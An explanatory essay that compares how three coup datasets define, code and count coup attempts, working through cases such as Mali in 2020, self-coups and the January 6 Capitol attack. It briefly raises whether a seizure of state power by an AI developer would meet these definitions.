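# What counts as a coup: how three datasets define and code attempts, and whether a seizure of power by an AI developer would qualify

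## The three coup datasets and what each counts as a coup

A coup is a sudden and illegal seizure of a country's government by a small group, most often soldiers. It differs from a revolution, in which large crowds take part, and from a civil war, in which organized forces fight for control of the state, although a coup can start a civil war. Most coups are bloodless. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and had become rarer by the 2000s, but a run of takeovers in Africa since 2020 has renewed news coverage of coups.

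Political scientists study coups largely by counting them, and their counts differ. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). The *Coup d'État Project*, run by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. The longer period explains only some of the gap, because the two teams also define a coup differently. The Cline Center acknowledges in *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) that no definition is universally accepted.

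The choice of definition hardly matters when a general drives tanks up to the presidential palace, but it matters a great deal in borderline cases. Companies and hired soldiers have taken part in seizures of power before, and some researchers now ask whether an AI developer (a company or project that builds the most capable AI systems, together with the people who direct it) could take over a state. Whether such a takeover would count as a coup depends on the definition used.

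### What a list records, and who uses it

A coup dataset, or coup list, is a table of events that its makers have judged to be coups, attempts or plots under one written definition. The codebook states that definition, the categories of event, and the rules for applying both. A coder compares news reports and histories of an event with the codebook and records a number in the table. People who use the table see the number but seldom how the coder interpreted the sources.

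Each row in Powell and Thyne's dataset stands for one event. Their codebook, *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), lists seven columns: the country's name, its numeric code, the year, the month, the day, the outcome, and the main source used to check the event. The outcome is 1 if the attempt failed and 2 if it succeeded. The dataset doesn't record who led the attempt or how many people died in it.

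The Center for Systemic Peace, a research group in Virginia, publishes a more detailed list. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, add the leader's name, the number of deaths, and a flag for successful coups after which the country became much less democratic or its central authority nearly collapsed. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, an older table in much the same format, lists Angola, 27 May 1977, with outcome 2, Nito Alves and Jose van Dunen as leaders, and 200 dead. In this scheme 2 means a failed attempt and 1 means a success, the reverse of Powell and Thyne's coding, so merging the two files without recoding one of them would mix up failures and successes.

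The Cline Center's dataset has the most columns, at 29. Each row has an identifier made from a country code and a date, so 00201062021 is the United States (country 002) on 6 January 2021. Other columns give the outcome, the kind of people who started the event, and what happened to the deposed leader.

Powell and Thyne expected most of their users to be other scholars. Someone studying civil wars might use the list to find out whether coups start wars, prolong them or cut them short. Someone studying democracy might ask whether coups derail it or occasionally make way for it by removing an entrenched autocrat. Powell and Thyne also thought governments might want to forecast which of the leaders they favor are likely to be overthrown. Much of the use is mechanical. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024), for example, starts with a few lines of code that download the Powell-Thyne file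 and count attempts and successes in each country.

Journalists rely on the lists too. Powell's web page for the project links to coverage by the BBC, *The Economist* and the *New York Times*. But Spanish-language news stories wrongly credited the Cline Center with documenting more than 300 cases of US involvement in coup attempts around the world. The Center had done no such study and posted a denial in English and Spanish. Its coders note whether any foreign government took part in an event, but they don't try to record which ones.

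### Makers, coverage and current state

Powell and Thyne compiled their list at the University of Kentucky by merging 14 earlier ones and checking the result against news archives. They found 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. They name no funder in the article's acknowledgments. They have kept adding events, and in May 2024, at about the time Zhu ran that script, the list had 491 attempts, roughly half of them successful. The project page has no running total.

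The current version is provisional. On 29 August 2026 Powell announced that the data now tentatively included an attempt in Niger that same day, that its outcome would follow within a week, and that larger updates in the coming weeks would bring "substantial revisions". In early December the announcement was still at the top of the page, and there was no sign of the revised edition. Until it appears, any total cited from this list needs the date of the file.

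The Niger entry is a fair example of how a row begins. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours across Niamey, the capital, before the defense ministry announced that the security forces had regained control. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so this one should be coded 1, as a failed attempt.

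The Cline Center list covers every country from 1945 on. The first release, in 2013, stopped at 2005. Version 2.2.2, dated 17 February 2026, contains 472 "realized" coups (those that removed or displaced their target), 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. A conspiracy is a planned coup that someone stopped before the plotters acted. The Center lists no outside funder on its pages for the data.

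This list has grown fast. Version 2.1.3, which ran to the end of 2023, had exactly 1,000 events, according to an earlier edition of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* page. Two years later it had 161 more, but not all of these had happened in the meantime. The Cline Center took 113 of them from other scholars' work and found the other 48 in its annual reviews of possible new events. Conspiracies rose by 76, attempts by 56 and realized coups by 29. So a good part of the apparent growth comes from conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne leave out.

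The project corrects small errors publicly. It released version 2.2.2 because the version from a week earlier had wrongly marked one event, in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, as a conspiracy.

Monty G. Marshall and Donna Ramsey Marshall produced the Systemic Peace list, the only one of the three with a declared government sponsor. The Political Instability Task Force, a research program funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, paid for the work, though Marshall and Marshall state that the views in it are theirs alone. The latest edition on the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page* covers 1946 to 2021, so it doesn't include the Niger takeover of 2023 or the attempt of 2026. The list is limited to countries with more than 500,000 people, of which there were 167 in 2021. It therefore omits the 1977 coup in the Seychelles, which Powell and Thyne include, because the islands' population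 is far below that threshold.

Marshall and Marshall sort events into successful coups, failed attempts, plots, and alleged plots. They are confident that they have recorded every successful coup and think their coverage of failed attempts is good, but they call their coverage of both kinds of plot questionable. The Center's data page gives no total for the events, and a total would mix entries of very uneven quality.

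### The three definitions

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to unseat the chief executive, the president, prime minister or monarch who holds the state's main governing power. "Overt" means that someone visibly moved to take power, so planning and rumor don't count.

The Cline Center defines a coup as an "organized effort to effect sudden and ..." removal of a national government's executive, or displacement of the authority of "the highest levels of one or more branches of government", so it also covers legislatures and courts. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) breaks this definition into five criteria. One or more people must have started the event. The target must have real control over national policy. The threat to the leaders' hold on power must be credible, the means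 must be illegal or irregular, and the effort must be organized.

Marshall and Marshall define a coup as a "forceful seizure of executive authority and office" by a dissident or opposition faction within the country's "ruling or political elites". The seizure must also substantially change the executive leadership and the previous regime's policies, but it need not change the form of government.

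| | Powell-Thyne list | Cline Center list | Systemic Peace list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perpetrator** | Armed or security forces, or civilian members of the government | Anyone; the perpetrators' relation to the government decides only the type of coup | A dissident or opposition faction within the ruling or political elites |
| **Target** | The chief executive | The executive, or the top level of any branch of national government | Executive authority and office |
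| **Means** | Illegal; violence not necessary | Illegal or irregular, sudden, organized | Forceful |
| **Threshold for an attempt** | A visible move to take power; plots and rumors stay out | Action against the target that poses a credible threat; plots enter as conspiracies | No separate test beyond the general definition; plots and alleged plots enter under their own codes |
| **Threshold for success** | Perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days | Target removed, displaced or stripped of authority; no minimum time | New executive exercises effective authority for at least one month |

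Two of these definitions need small corrections before a coder can use them. Powell and Thyne's codebook quotes their article but has "head of state" where the article has "executive". Taken literally, the codebook would exclude the overthrow of a prime minister in any country where a king or a ceremonial president is head of state. Powell and Thyne plainly don't intend that, since their article treats prime ministers as possible targets and the current project page uses "executive" again. "Chief executive" is therefore the safer reading.

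The Marshalls' definition describes a completed coup, but their dataset has a separate code for failed attempts, which change neither the leadership nor its policies. The sensible reading is that an attempt is an effort that would have met the definition had it succeeded, but coders must then judge what the plotters would have done in office.

The three datasets differ on the self-coup (also auto-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish), in which the sitting chief executive illegally seizes extra power. The Cline Center counts it as one type of coup. Powell and Thyne exclude it, as do the Marshalls, but the Marshalls flag it in a companion file. Each row of that file is a country in a given year, and separate columns mark self-coups, invasions, rebel victories, assassinations and forced resignations, none of which the Marshalls count as coups.

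### An easy case: Mali, August 2020

On 18 August 2020, soldiers in Mali fired into the air and took control of an army base. Little was known about their motives at that point, according to the Inter Press Service report *Another Mutiny Turned Coup* (2020). Senior government officials were then arrested, and tanks appeared in the streets of Bamako, the capital. Military Wiki's *2020 Malian coup d'état* records that President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta resigned along with his prime minister and entire cabinet, and that Colonel Assimi Goïta declared himself leader of a new ruling committee.

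If the soldiers had stopped at the base, this would have been a mutiny, which Powell and Thyne do not count unless someone challenges the chief executive. The arrests made it a coup attempt because the perpetrators were serving soldiers, their target was the president, they had no legal power to remove him, and they acted openly. How the outcome is coded depends on who was in charge a week later. A photograph in World Politics Review's *Mali's Junta Is Rewriting West Africa's Playbook on Post-Coup 'Transitions'* shows demonstrators in Bamako on 8 September, three weeks after the arrests, holding a banner of Goïta, whom the caption identifies as leader of the junta running the country. Under Powell and Thyne's rules, the event should therefore get a 2.

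The event also meets the Cline Center's five criteria. A group of colonels started it, the president controlled national policy, the threat to him was clearly credible, and the means were illegal. A coder might have hesitated only over organization, on the first afternoon, when the event still looked like a mutiny, but tanks in the capital and a named ruling committee make a spontaneous outburst unlikely. Because Keïta lost office, it counts as a realized military coup.

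It might also get a second label. According to the text copied in *List of coups and coup attempts*, an unfinished draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv, the Center's earlier codebook had a separate type for leaders who resign under imminent threat of illegal removal, and types could overlap. The second label wouldn't change whether it counts as a coup.

The Systemic Peace rules are slightly harder to apply. The phrase "ruling or political elites" doesn't make clear whether army colonels count, but the Marshalls' lists include many majors and generals, so in practice they do. Mali is among the countries in the Princeton University library's catalogue entry for the list, *Coups d'Etat 1946-2021*, so its size doesn't exclude it. The seizure was forceful and removed the whole executive. It is harder to say whether policy changed substantially, and the codebook offers no measure of it.

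The remaining requirement is a month in power. The colonels soon set up a civilian-led transitional government, and the same group carried out the next coup, in May 2021, as World Politics Review notes. The old executive did not return within a month, whether one treats the junta or the transitional government as the new one. The event should therefore get a 1, which means success in this list.

### The coder's questions

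Mali is an easy case because every answer supports the same classification. In harder cases the answers conflict, so it helps to consider them one at a time.

1. **Who acted?** A state insider is a member of the armed or security forces, or a civilian who holds a position in the government. Everyone else is an outsider, including company heads, rebels and private citizens. Powell and Thyne require an insider. The Cline Center does not, and has a type, the dissident coup, for events that a small group of discontented people begins, whether or not they hold office.
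2. **What did they attack?** It may have been the chief executive, or it may have been a legislature or a court. The coder also has to check whether the attacker *was* the chief executive, which would make it a self-coup.
3. **Was the act illegal, and was it forceful?** An act can be one without the other, and the three teams do not ask for the same thing.
4. **How far did it get?** A plot ends before anyone acts. An attempt requires action, and for Powell and Thyne the action must be overt. Success takes seven days in power on their list and a month on the Marshalls', while the Cline Center asks only whether the target lost its authority.

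## Who can carry out a coup

Scholars mostly agree that the target of a coup is a country's leader, but they disagree much more about who can stage one. Powell and Thyne compared 14 earlier definitions before writing their own, and seven of those focus on the armed forces. Finer specifies "the armed forces" and Thompson the slightly narrower "regular armed forces", while McGowan also includes the security services and the police.

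Under the broadest definitions, almost any group can carry out a coup. Taylor and Jodice include "groups, cliques, cabals, parties and factions", inside or outside the government. Ferguson includes mercenaries. Banks doesn't specify a perpetrator and counts revolutions too. The Cline Center's list is also among the broadest, because it includes coups by anyone.

Powell and Thyne took a position in between, requiring that a coup involve a state insider. They consider Marshall and Marshall's definition one of the two closest to their own, although its phrase "ruling or political elites" could cover more people than theirs does.

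The choice affects many events. Powell and Thyne rejected about 810 of the alleged coups in the 14 lists. Of these, 153 were insurgent fighting, 43 were popular protests, 25 were assassinations or assassination attempts, and 18 were attacks by foreign governments or mercenaries. These 239 events make up nearly three in ten of the rejections, and most of them were rejected because nobody inside the state had taken part. Powell and Thyne add that most of the events they rejected fitted the definitions of the scholars who had listed them.

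### Keeping coups apart from wars and revolutions

Powell and Thyne object to broad definitions mainly because they mix coups with other kinds of upheaval. A civil war can draw in much of the population, including people with no ties to the government. In 1981, for example, the FMLN guerrillas in El Salvador launched their first major offensive and urged soldiers to defect. At least one earlier list counted this as a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne excluded it because no part of the government helped the rebels. They also excluded the South Korean student protests of March 1960, which eventually led to President Rhee's resignation, because nobody in the government had tried to seize power.

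This is a good reason to leave out guerrilla armies and crowds, since data on rebel offensives would tell us little about why officers turn on their president. But it isn't a reason to leave out a small group of outsiders. If thirty armed private citizens seized the president's office overnight, nobody would mistake that for a civil war or a mass uprising, yet Powell and Thyne's rule would exclude it too.

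A definition could separate coups from revolutions by limiting the number of participants, whatever their jobs. Powell and Thyne note in a footnote that Morrison and Stevenson required in 1972 that a coup happen "without overt mass participation", and that several later scholars adopted the condition. The need to separate coups from revolutions therefore justifies some restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction should be the one Powell and Thyne chose.

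Powell and Thyne's insider rule also depends on facts that a coder may not have. They count the killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 as part of a coup because the killers belonged to a conspiracy within the state. They exclude killings from outside the government, and give the 1994 assassination of President Habyarimana of Rwanda as an example. But the coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, a stricter case list from Pennsylvania State University, lists Habyarimana's removal as a successful coup. People still dispute who killed him, so a coder applying the insider rule has to take a side.

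### Civilians who start a coup and soldiers who decide it

In 1962 Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, tried to take power and failed because he couldn't win enough support in the army. Powell and Thyne consider this clearly a coup attempt and point out that a definition limited to attempts by soldiers would exclude it.

They argue more generally that any success rate calculated from a soldiers-only list would be too high. Civilian members of a government often start a coup alone, and the army decides later whether it will work. The list records a success if the army joins in, but omits the failure if the army stays out, because no soldier took part.

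I find no flaw in that mechanism, but Powell and Thyne exaggerate its effect.

Powell and Thyne warn of a dataset with "only successful coup attempts", but soldiers-only lists include many failed attempts by soldiers. The bias affects only attempts that civilians start, and they don't estimate how many of those there are. Senegal is also a less clear example than it could be. They write that Dia lacked support "throughout the military", so some soldiers may have backed him, and a few might have been enough for a soldiers-only list to include the attempt.

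Powell and Thyne's own rule has the same weakness when an outsider starts the coup. If a private citizen organizes a coup and asks officers to join, the event counts only if they agree, because at least one perpetrator must be a state insider. If they refuse, the list omits the failed attempt. The list will therefore tend to make coups that outsiders start look more successful than they are. A list that accepts any perpetrator avoids this problem.

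### A rule that requires a serving soldier

*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* starts from Powell and Thyne's events but applies a narrower test, and it counts 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006. At least one perpetrator must be a current member of the military or security forces, with a publicly acknowledged rank or title outside the cabinet. A civilian defense minister acting without any soldiers therefore wouldn't qualify. Neither would an officer whom the regime had already dismissed, or an allied warlord with no official rank.

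Former rebels are harder to classify because, after a peace deal, a rebel commander may join the national army on paper while still running his own troops. The compilers count him as a soldier if his group has also received a formal position in the government, such as a ministry.

This test depends on formal position, even when the person holding it has little power. In April 1970, Haitian Colonel Octave Cayard took three Coast Guard cutters and shelled the National Palace. President François Duvalier had marginalized the Coast Guard, and his strongest security forces were outside the regular chain of command. Cayard had little power within the regime, but the event counts as a failed coup because he had a current rank.

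The compilers also consider when soldiers join. A defector's coup counts if the defector plans it with serving soldiers or uses them to carry it out, but not if army units join only after it has begun. Applying this condition to civilian plotters would remove the bias that Powell and Thyne describe, because the army could no longer bring an event onto the list by joining partway through. But the list would then lose successful coups by civilians as well as failed ones.

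Two of Powell and Thyne's successful coups fail the stricter test because the leader of the group that took power had defected earlier. One is the fall of Afghanistan's Najibullah government in April 1992. The other is the removal of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic on 20 September 1979, which the compilers describe as a foreign invasion led by French paratroopers.

### Foreign backers and foreign armies

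Bokassa's removal fits poorly with Powell and Thyne's stated reason for the insider rule, which is to exclude invasions. They allow foreigners only a supporting role in a coup. The 1953 coup in Iran counts because Iranians overthrew Prime Minister Mosaddeq, even though it probably wouldn't have happened without the CIA. The fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 doesn't count because the Tanzanian army drove him out.

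Under this rule, foreign help can be indispensable and still count as "supporting". The rule depends on who removed the leader, which a coder can usually establish more easily than who had the idea or paid for it. This is harder to establish when foreign troops and local politicians arrive together, as they did in the Central African Republic. Powell and Thyne's coding of that case implies that the local side led, while the Penn State compilers thought the French did.

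Marshall and Marshall instead exclude any overthrow by invading foreign forces, or with their "crucial support". Their codebook lists eight such invasions, including Uganda in 1979 but not the Central African Republic. The list also includes Afghanistan in November 2001, where Afghan rebels ousted the Taliban with American help. A coder who asked only who led the overthrow might well have decided that the Afghans did, but the Marshalls treat it as an invasion because the American support was crucial. Their exclusion wouldn't remove Iran in 1953, however important the CIA was, because the CIA was not an invading force.

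The Marshalls' approach also weakens the case for the insider rule, because a list's definition can explicitly exclude foreign armies without excluding domestic outsiders.

The Cline Center includes many of these events and labels them foreign-backed coups. On 12 February 1998, Nigerian troops captured Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and ousted the military regime. The Marshalls list this as an invasion, but SamuelRiv's copy of the Cline Center data lists a successful foreign-backed coup on that date.

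### The Cline Center's types of coup

The table below lists the types of coup in SamuelRiv's copy of the Cline Center's codebook for 1945 to 2019. The last column applies the previous section's definition of a state insider. The Center issued a revised codebook in February 2026.

| Type | Who starts it | State insider? |
|---|---|---|
| **Military** | Soldiers who are not part of a ruling junta; not police, security forces or retired officers | Yes |
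| **Palace** | Ministers, other senior executive officials or members of a ruling junta; not legislators | Yes |
| **Dissident** | A small group of discontented people, such as former officers, former leaders, religious leaders, legislators or civilians | Usually not; legislators are a doubtful case |
| **Rebel** | An organized armed group that has broken with the government and is fighting it | No |
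| **Foreign-backed** | A foreign power, often with local partners | Only the local partners, if they hold state positions |
| **Popular revolt** | Large crowds, or elites who remove a leader to satisfy them | Only the elites, if they hold state positions |
| **Auto-coup** | The sitting chief executive | Yes |
| **Forced resignation** | Anyone who makes a leader resign by threatening illegal removal | Depends on who makes the threat |
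| **Counter-coup** | Members of the old regime, within a month of losing power | Depends on whether they still hold a position |
| **Other** | Unidentified people, or people who fit no other type | Unknown or variable |

The types can overlap, so the removal of President Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 is both a military and a palace coup. Some types describe the circumstances more than the people who carry out the coup. For example, a forced resignation could be the work of generals, ministers or an armed gang.

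The police have no obvious place in this scheme, because the definitions of military and dissident coups both exclude them. A national police chief might count as a senior executive official and so fit the palace type, but a group of ordinary officers would presumably fall under "other". This problem doesn't arise for Powell and Thyne, who count the police as part of the security services.

The Cline Center acknowledges that other researchers might call an attack by outsiders an insurgency or a civil conflict, and it leaves users of the data to choose between the broader and the narrower definition. This is reasonable, because users can delete events from a broad list but can't recover events that a narrow list never included. The Center has itself benefited from events that Powell and Thyne discarded, which supplied 66 of the 94 events it added in January 2025, according to its release notes.

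The narrower definition is hard to reproduce in practice. A user who kept only military and palace coups would miss any coups by ordinary police officers. Adding the dissident type would include coups by legislators, but also those by private citizens. When an event is labeled both military and dissident, the labels don't show whether the soldiers led or only helped.

Users may also not bother to choose. Taylor and Jodice noted that their broad category didn't match the classical definition of a coup, but Powell and Thyne found that researchers had still used it several times to test theories of coups. The same could easily happen with the Cline Center's list. Its successful coups include a rebel coup dated 27 September 1996, the day the Taliban captured Kabul. Marshall and Marshall classify that event as a rebel victory in an armed conflict, and a researcher who counted it as a coup would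 be making the mistake Powell and Thyne warned about.

### Two conspiracies in the United States

Before January 6, 2021, the Cline Center's list had two entries for the United States, both conspiracies, according to *With coup label, Capitol rioters join communist party and White supremacists*, a CNN report that the local television station KTVZ carried in 2021.

The older entry, from 1948, concerns 11 members of the Communist Party USA. Prosecutors accused them of advocating the overthrow of the government, which was a crime under the Smith Act of 1940. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1951, with two justices dissenting, but its later decisions largely dismantled the act.

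The other entry is from 1996, when Chevie Kehoe and Daniel Lewis Lee killed an Arkansas gun dealer, his wife and their eight-year-old daughter, and stole cash, guns and ammunition. According to a federal appeals court, Kehoe had founded a group called the Aryan Peoples Republic and wanted to set up an independent white nation in the Pacific Northwest.

Neither case fits the Center's own criteria well. Advocating a revolution falls short of organizing one. The murders in Arkansas posed no credible threat to anyone who controlled national policy, and a new state in the Northwest would have taken territory from the United States without removing its government. A conspiracy is unfinished by definition, and Kehoe's group was stockpiling weapons, but a coup conspiracy should still include a plan to remove or displace the national leadership, and the court's account describes a plan to secede.

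An insider rule would have excluded both events, because none of the people involved held a state position. Without that rule, coders have to use the remaining criteria to exclude sedition, terrorism and separatism, and they seem to have applied those criteria loosely here. Both events were on the list in early 2021. The Cline Center removed two cases in its December 2022 revision, but its release notes don't identify them.

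### Powerful people without office

The insider rule is hardest to defend when applied to people who have great influence over a government but no position in it, such as the owner of a large company or a television network. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021) lists "business owners" among those who might start a dissident coup, as does the center's 2022 statement. The codebook passage that SamuelRiv copied and KTVZ quoted doesn't mention business owners, but it includes civilians, so the omission doesn't affect the coding.

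In the Systemic Peace list, who can carry out a coup depends on what "ruling or political elites" means, and Marshall and Marshall don't define it. "Political" presumably includes people outside the "ruling" elite, and the definition also mentions an opposition faction, so the leader of a major opposition party probably qualifies without holding office. It is much less clear whether money is enough. If a billionaire finances several parties and regularly advises ministers, one coder might consider him part of the political elite, while another might consider him a member of the economic elite who merely has access to politicians.

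The codebook's examples don't show how Marshall and Marshall would classify a seizure of power by a small group of wealthy conspirators, because in the relevant cases a large armed movement did the fighting. In Bolivia in 1952, Víctor Paz Estenssoro became president after an uprising led by his party. He had won an annulled presidential election the year before, so he was surely a member of the political elite, but Marshall and Marshall list the event as a rebel victory. They also list the Houthi takeover of Yemen in 2015 as a rebel victory, although fighters loyal to a former president took part.

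Powell and Thyne's phrase "within the state apparatus" is much clearer, and it excludes a company owner without a government post. Researchers who borrow the definition don't always keep that limit. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* adopts it but describes the perpetrators as "elites within the existing power structure", which could easily include such an owner. A study that uses this wording with Powell and Thyne's data would describe a wider group of people than the data cover.

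A rich outsider can also act through insiders. Powell and Thyne's rule on supporting roles covers foreign powers, and they don't discuss domestic sponsors. If the same reasoning applies, a businessman who pays colonels to overthrow the president plays a supporting role, and the event counts as a coup attempt. It wouldn't count if he sent only his own security guards and no soldier or official joined them.

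## What must be attacked, and whether leaders can stage coups themselves

Powell and Thyne count an event only if someone tries to unseat the chief executive. This excludes mutinies, such as a revolt by a handful of Nepalese police over poor food rations, in which nobody challenged the prime minister. It also excludes attacks on a leader's colleagues. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Arturo Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, so the event isn't in their dataset.

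South Vietnam's purge of December 1964 is missing for the same reason. Military leaders dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but they didn't try to remove President Phan Khac Suu.

The Cline Center also counts efforts to displace the authority of the highest level of any branch of national government. The purge in South Vietnam easily meets that test, and it should count as a realized coup because the officers abolished the legislature. Argentina is less clear. Ministers have real control over policy, but the president is the highest level of the executive branch, and he kept his post. Coders might disagree about whether forcing out a whole cabinet displaces the top of the executive or only changes the president's team.

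Powell and Thyne say their rule separates coups from "less extreme mechanisms of pressuring the leadership". That phrase fits the Nepalese police and perhaps Argentina, but not South Vietnam. Officers who abolish a legislature and jail politicians change a government more than plotters whose attack on the president collapses within hours, yet Powell and Thyne count only the failed attack as a coup attempt.

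A better argument for the narrow rule is that it is easier to apply. Coders can usually agree on whether a chief executive has lost office, but it is much harder to tell when a legislature has lost its authority, especially if it keeps meeting.

Researchers who use the narrow rule can still disagree about which events meet it. Powell and Thyne rejected 46 alleged coups because nobody had challenged the chief executive's position. Judging by the percentages in their article, about seven of these were on Thompson's list, although Thompson also defines a coup as targeting the chief executive.

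### Presidents, prime ministers and kings

Powell and Thyne's codebook mistakenly has "head of state" instead of "executive", which would change how coders classify some events. Their article treats the Thai army's removal of Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006 as a coup. The codebook's wording would exclude it, because nobody attacked the head of state, the king, who stayed on the throne.

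In 1960, King Mahendra of Nepal, the head of state, dismissed the elected prime minister, B. P. Koirala, and had him arrested. Powell and Thyne mention this as an example of a coup, which makes sense only if the prime minister was the chief executive. A coder who thought the king already held the main governing power would have to call it a self-coup and leave it out.

Powell and Thyne's example from South Vietnam has a similar problem. Suu was chief of state, while Prime Minister Tran Van Huong ran the government. Huong also survived the December purge, so they were right to exclude it whichever man counts as the leader. But the military removed Huong the following month and left Suu in place, which a coder watching only Suu would have missed.

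It is unclear who attacked whom in Senegal in 1962. Powell and Thyne describe a failed coup by Prime Minister Mamadou Dia, while Marshall and Marshall's list of self-coups names President Léopold Sédar Senghor in its entry for December 1962. Both men held executive power, and the crisis ended with Dia in prison and Senghor in sole charge. Each may have tried to take power from the other, so both accounts could be right.

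### The dispute over self-coups

The target of a self-coup is usually a legislature, a court or an election. Powell and Thyne give the example of Khaled el-Azm, who became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. They consider his rise constitutional, and they don't count his later attempt to go beyond the constitution as a coup because he was already the leader. They removed 52 such events from the lists they merged.

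The word first meant nearly the opposite. In *Forum*, a collection of essays on the attack on the US Capitol, Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) trace the term to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who used it in 1639 for bold and unlawful acts by princes, supposedly for the common good. People later used it for Napoleon III's dissolution of the National Assembly in 1851, when he was already president of France. Scholars narrowed the term in the twentieth century, as soldiers overthrew one government after another.

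A dataset's definition of a coup need not follow the history of the word. Powell and Ben Hammou defend narrow definitions by arguing that different people using different methods probably have different motives and effects. This seems right for self-coups. An officer who plots against the president has to win over other units without being caught, whereas the president already commands them. Powell and Thyne's seven-day test of success also doesn't work for self-coups, because a sitting president already holds power.

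Success rates also differ by type of coup. In an interview about the attack on the US Capitol, Scott Althaus, the Cline Center's director, told the Illinois News Bureau, his university's press office, that 75% of self-coups had succeeded, compared with 56% of military coups and 16% of dissident coups. The self-coup figure comes from only about 40 events and may be too high, since coders may miss attempts that a president abandons early. But *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses a different definition, reports a similar rate, with 87 successes in 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024.

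These reasons justify analyzing self-coups separately, but not leaving them unrecorded. In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja dissolved a court that opposed him and called a referendum so that he could stay for a third term. Soldiers overthrew him in 2010. Powell and Thyne list the soldiers' coup but not the president's power grab, so a researcher studying what provoked the soldiers would need another source.

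A self-coup can also follow an attempt to overthrow the leader. The Marshalls list a self-coup by President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey in July 2016, the same month that part of the army tried to overthrow him.

The Marshalls' separate column for self-coups avoids this problem, because researchers can include or ignore those events. Powell and Thyne's file of rejected candidates also has a column for self-coups, but it draws on older lists, most of which weren't designed to record them. Powell and Thyne refer readers who want such events to Polity, a dataset on political regimes that the Center for Systemic Peace also produces.

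The Marshalls' column requires the executive both to subvert the constitution and to impose an autocratic regime, so it leaves out self-coups that fail. The Marshalls also have not kept self-coups entirely out of their main list. Powell and Thyne's figures imply that about a dozen of the coups in the 2007 edition were self-coups.

These events are hard to date. The Marshalls date the one by President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela to August 2017, while Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba, in their essay for Powell and colleagues, describe his consolidation of power as a process that ran from 2014 to 2021. The Cline Center requires a "sudden" effort, which should exclude the slow accumulation of power but might include a single dramatic step within it.

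### January 6, 2021, under the Cline Center's five criteria

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's victory in the 2020 election. Trump had falsely claimed for weeks that the election was rigged, and had urged the crowd to march on the Capitol. Lawmakers went into hiding, and Congress finished the certification after police and the National Guard cleared the building.

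The Cline Center issued a provisional statement two days later, using only information available by the end of January 7, and a finding on January 27.

| Criterion | January 8 | January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone started the event** | Met | Met |
| **The target has real control over national policy** | Met; the target was Congress | Met |
| **There is a credible threat to the leaders' hold on power** | Met | Met |
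| **The means are illegal or irregular, and serve to seize, remove or disable the target** | Open; the attackers may have wanted only to disrupt government | Met; one or more groups meant to take over Congress's power to certify the election and keep Trump in office |
| **The effort is organized** | Open; it was unclear whether anyone had planned a seizure of power | Met; one or more groups had planned and equipped themselves for violence |

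The Center left the question of illegal means open, even though breaking into the Capitol was plainly a crime, because the fourth criterion is also about purpose. A crowd that breaks in to disrupt a session commits political violence, but it attempts a coup only if it wants to change who controls the government. The Center said that the theme of the rally before the attack, overturning the election result, didn't prove such an aim. It relied instead on official documents, participants' statements, and details in videos and images.

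The Center had already decided on January 8 that the violence wasn't a riot, because another of its datasets defines riots as spontaneous and many participants had reportedly come armed and expecting violence. But the fifth criterion remained open because the Center still wanted to know whether anyone had planned to seize power.

The January 27 statement doesn't fully answer that question. It finds that one or more groups had planned for violence and that one or more intended to usurp Congress's authority, but it doesn't say that these were the same groups. The groups that planned an attack may not have wanted to take power, and those that did may have planned little. Drew Kinney's essay for Powell and colleagues partly addresses this by citing federal investigators who concluded that far-right groups such as the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers had carefully organized an armed assault on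 the seat of government.

The third criterion is arguably the most doubtful, yet the Center argues for it the least. PolitiFact explains the threat by noting that thousands of people advanced on or entered the Capitol, and that lawmakers had to stop their work and leave. This shows that lawmakers were in danger, but the criterion is about their hold on power. Occupying the building for a few hours couldn't by itself have made Trump the winner. The threat was credible only if the attackers might have harmed lawmakers or delayed the certification long enough for someone to exploit the delay. Both were possible, but the Center should have made that case.

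PolitiFact also reports that the Center's decision required six researchers to agree after they had reviewed the public evidence separately and compared notes. This helps guard against one person's political views, but it can't correct a flaw in the criteria.

The finding depends on the part of the definition that covers other branches of government. PolitiFact quotes a 2013 definition from the Cline Center that mentions only "the executive authority of an independent government", which wouldn't cover Congress. But Powell and Ben Hammou attribute the longer wording to 2013 too. The Center's log for the weeks after January 6 shows only a corrected typo in the definition of a realized coup and a note about country codes, with no sign that the Center rewrote its definition to fit the attack.

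### The added finding of a self-coup

In January 2021 the Center classified the event as an attempted dissident coup. It said it would add the self-coup label if clear evidence emerged that the executive branch was involved. Althaus repeated this a year later in the Illinois News Bureau's *How do we define what happened on Jan. 6, 2021?*, where he called the attack the most complex event the project had evaluated. He also said the Center normally waits much longer before judging an event, because many uncertainties clear up with time.

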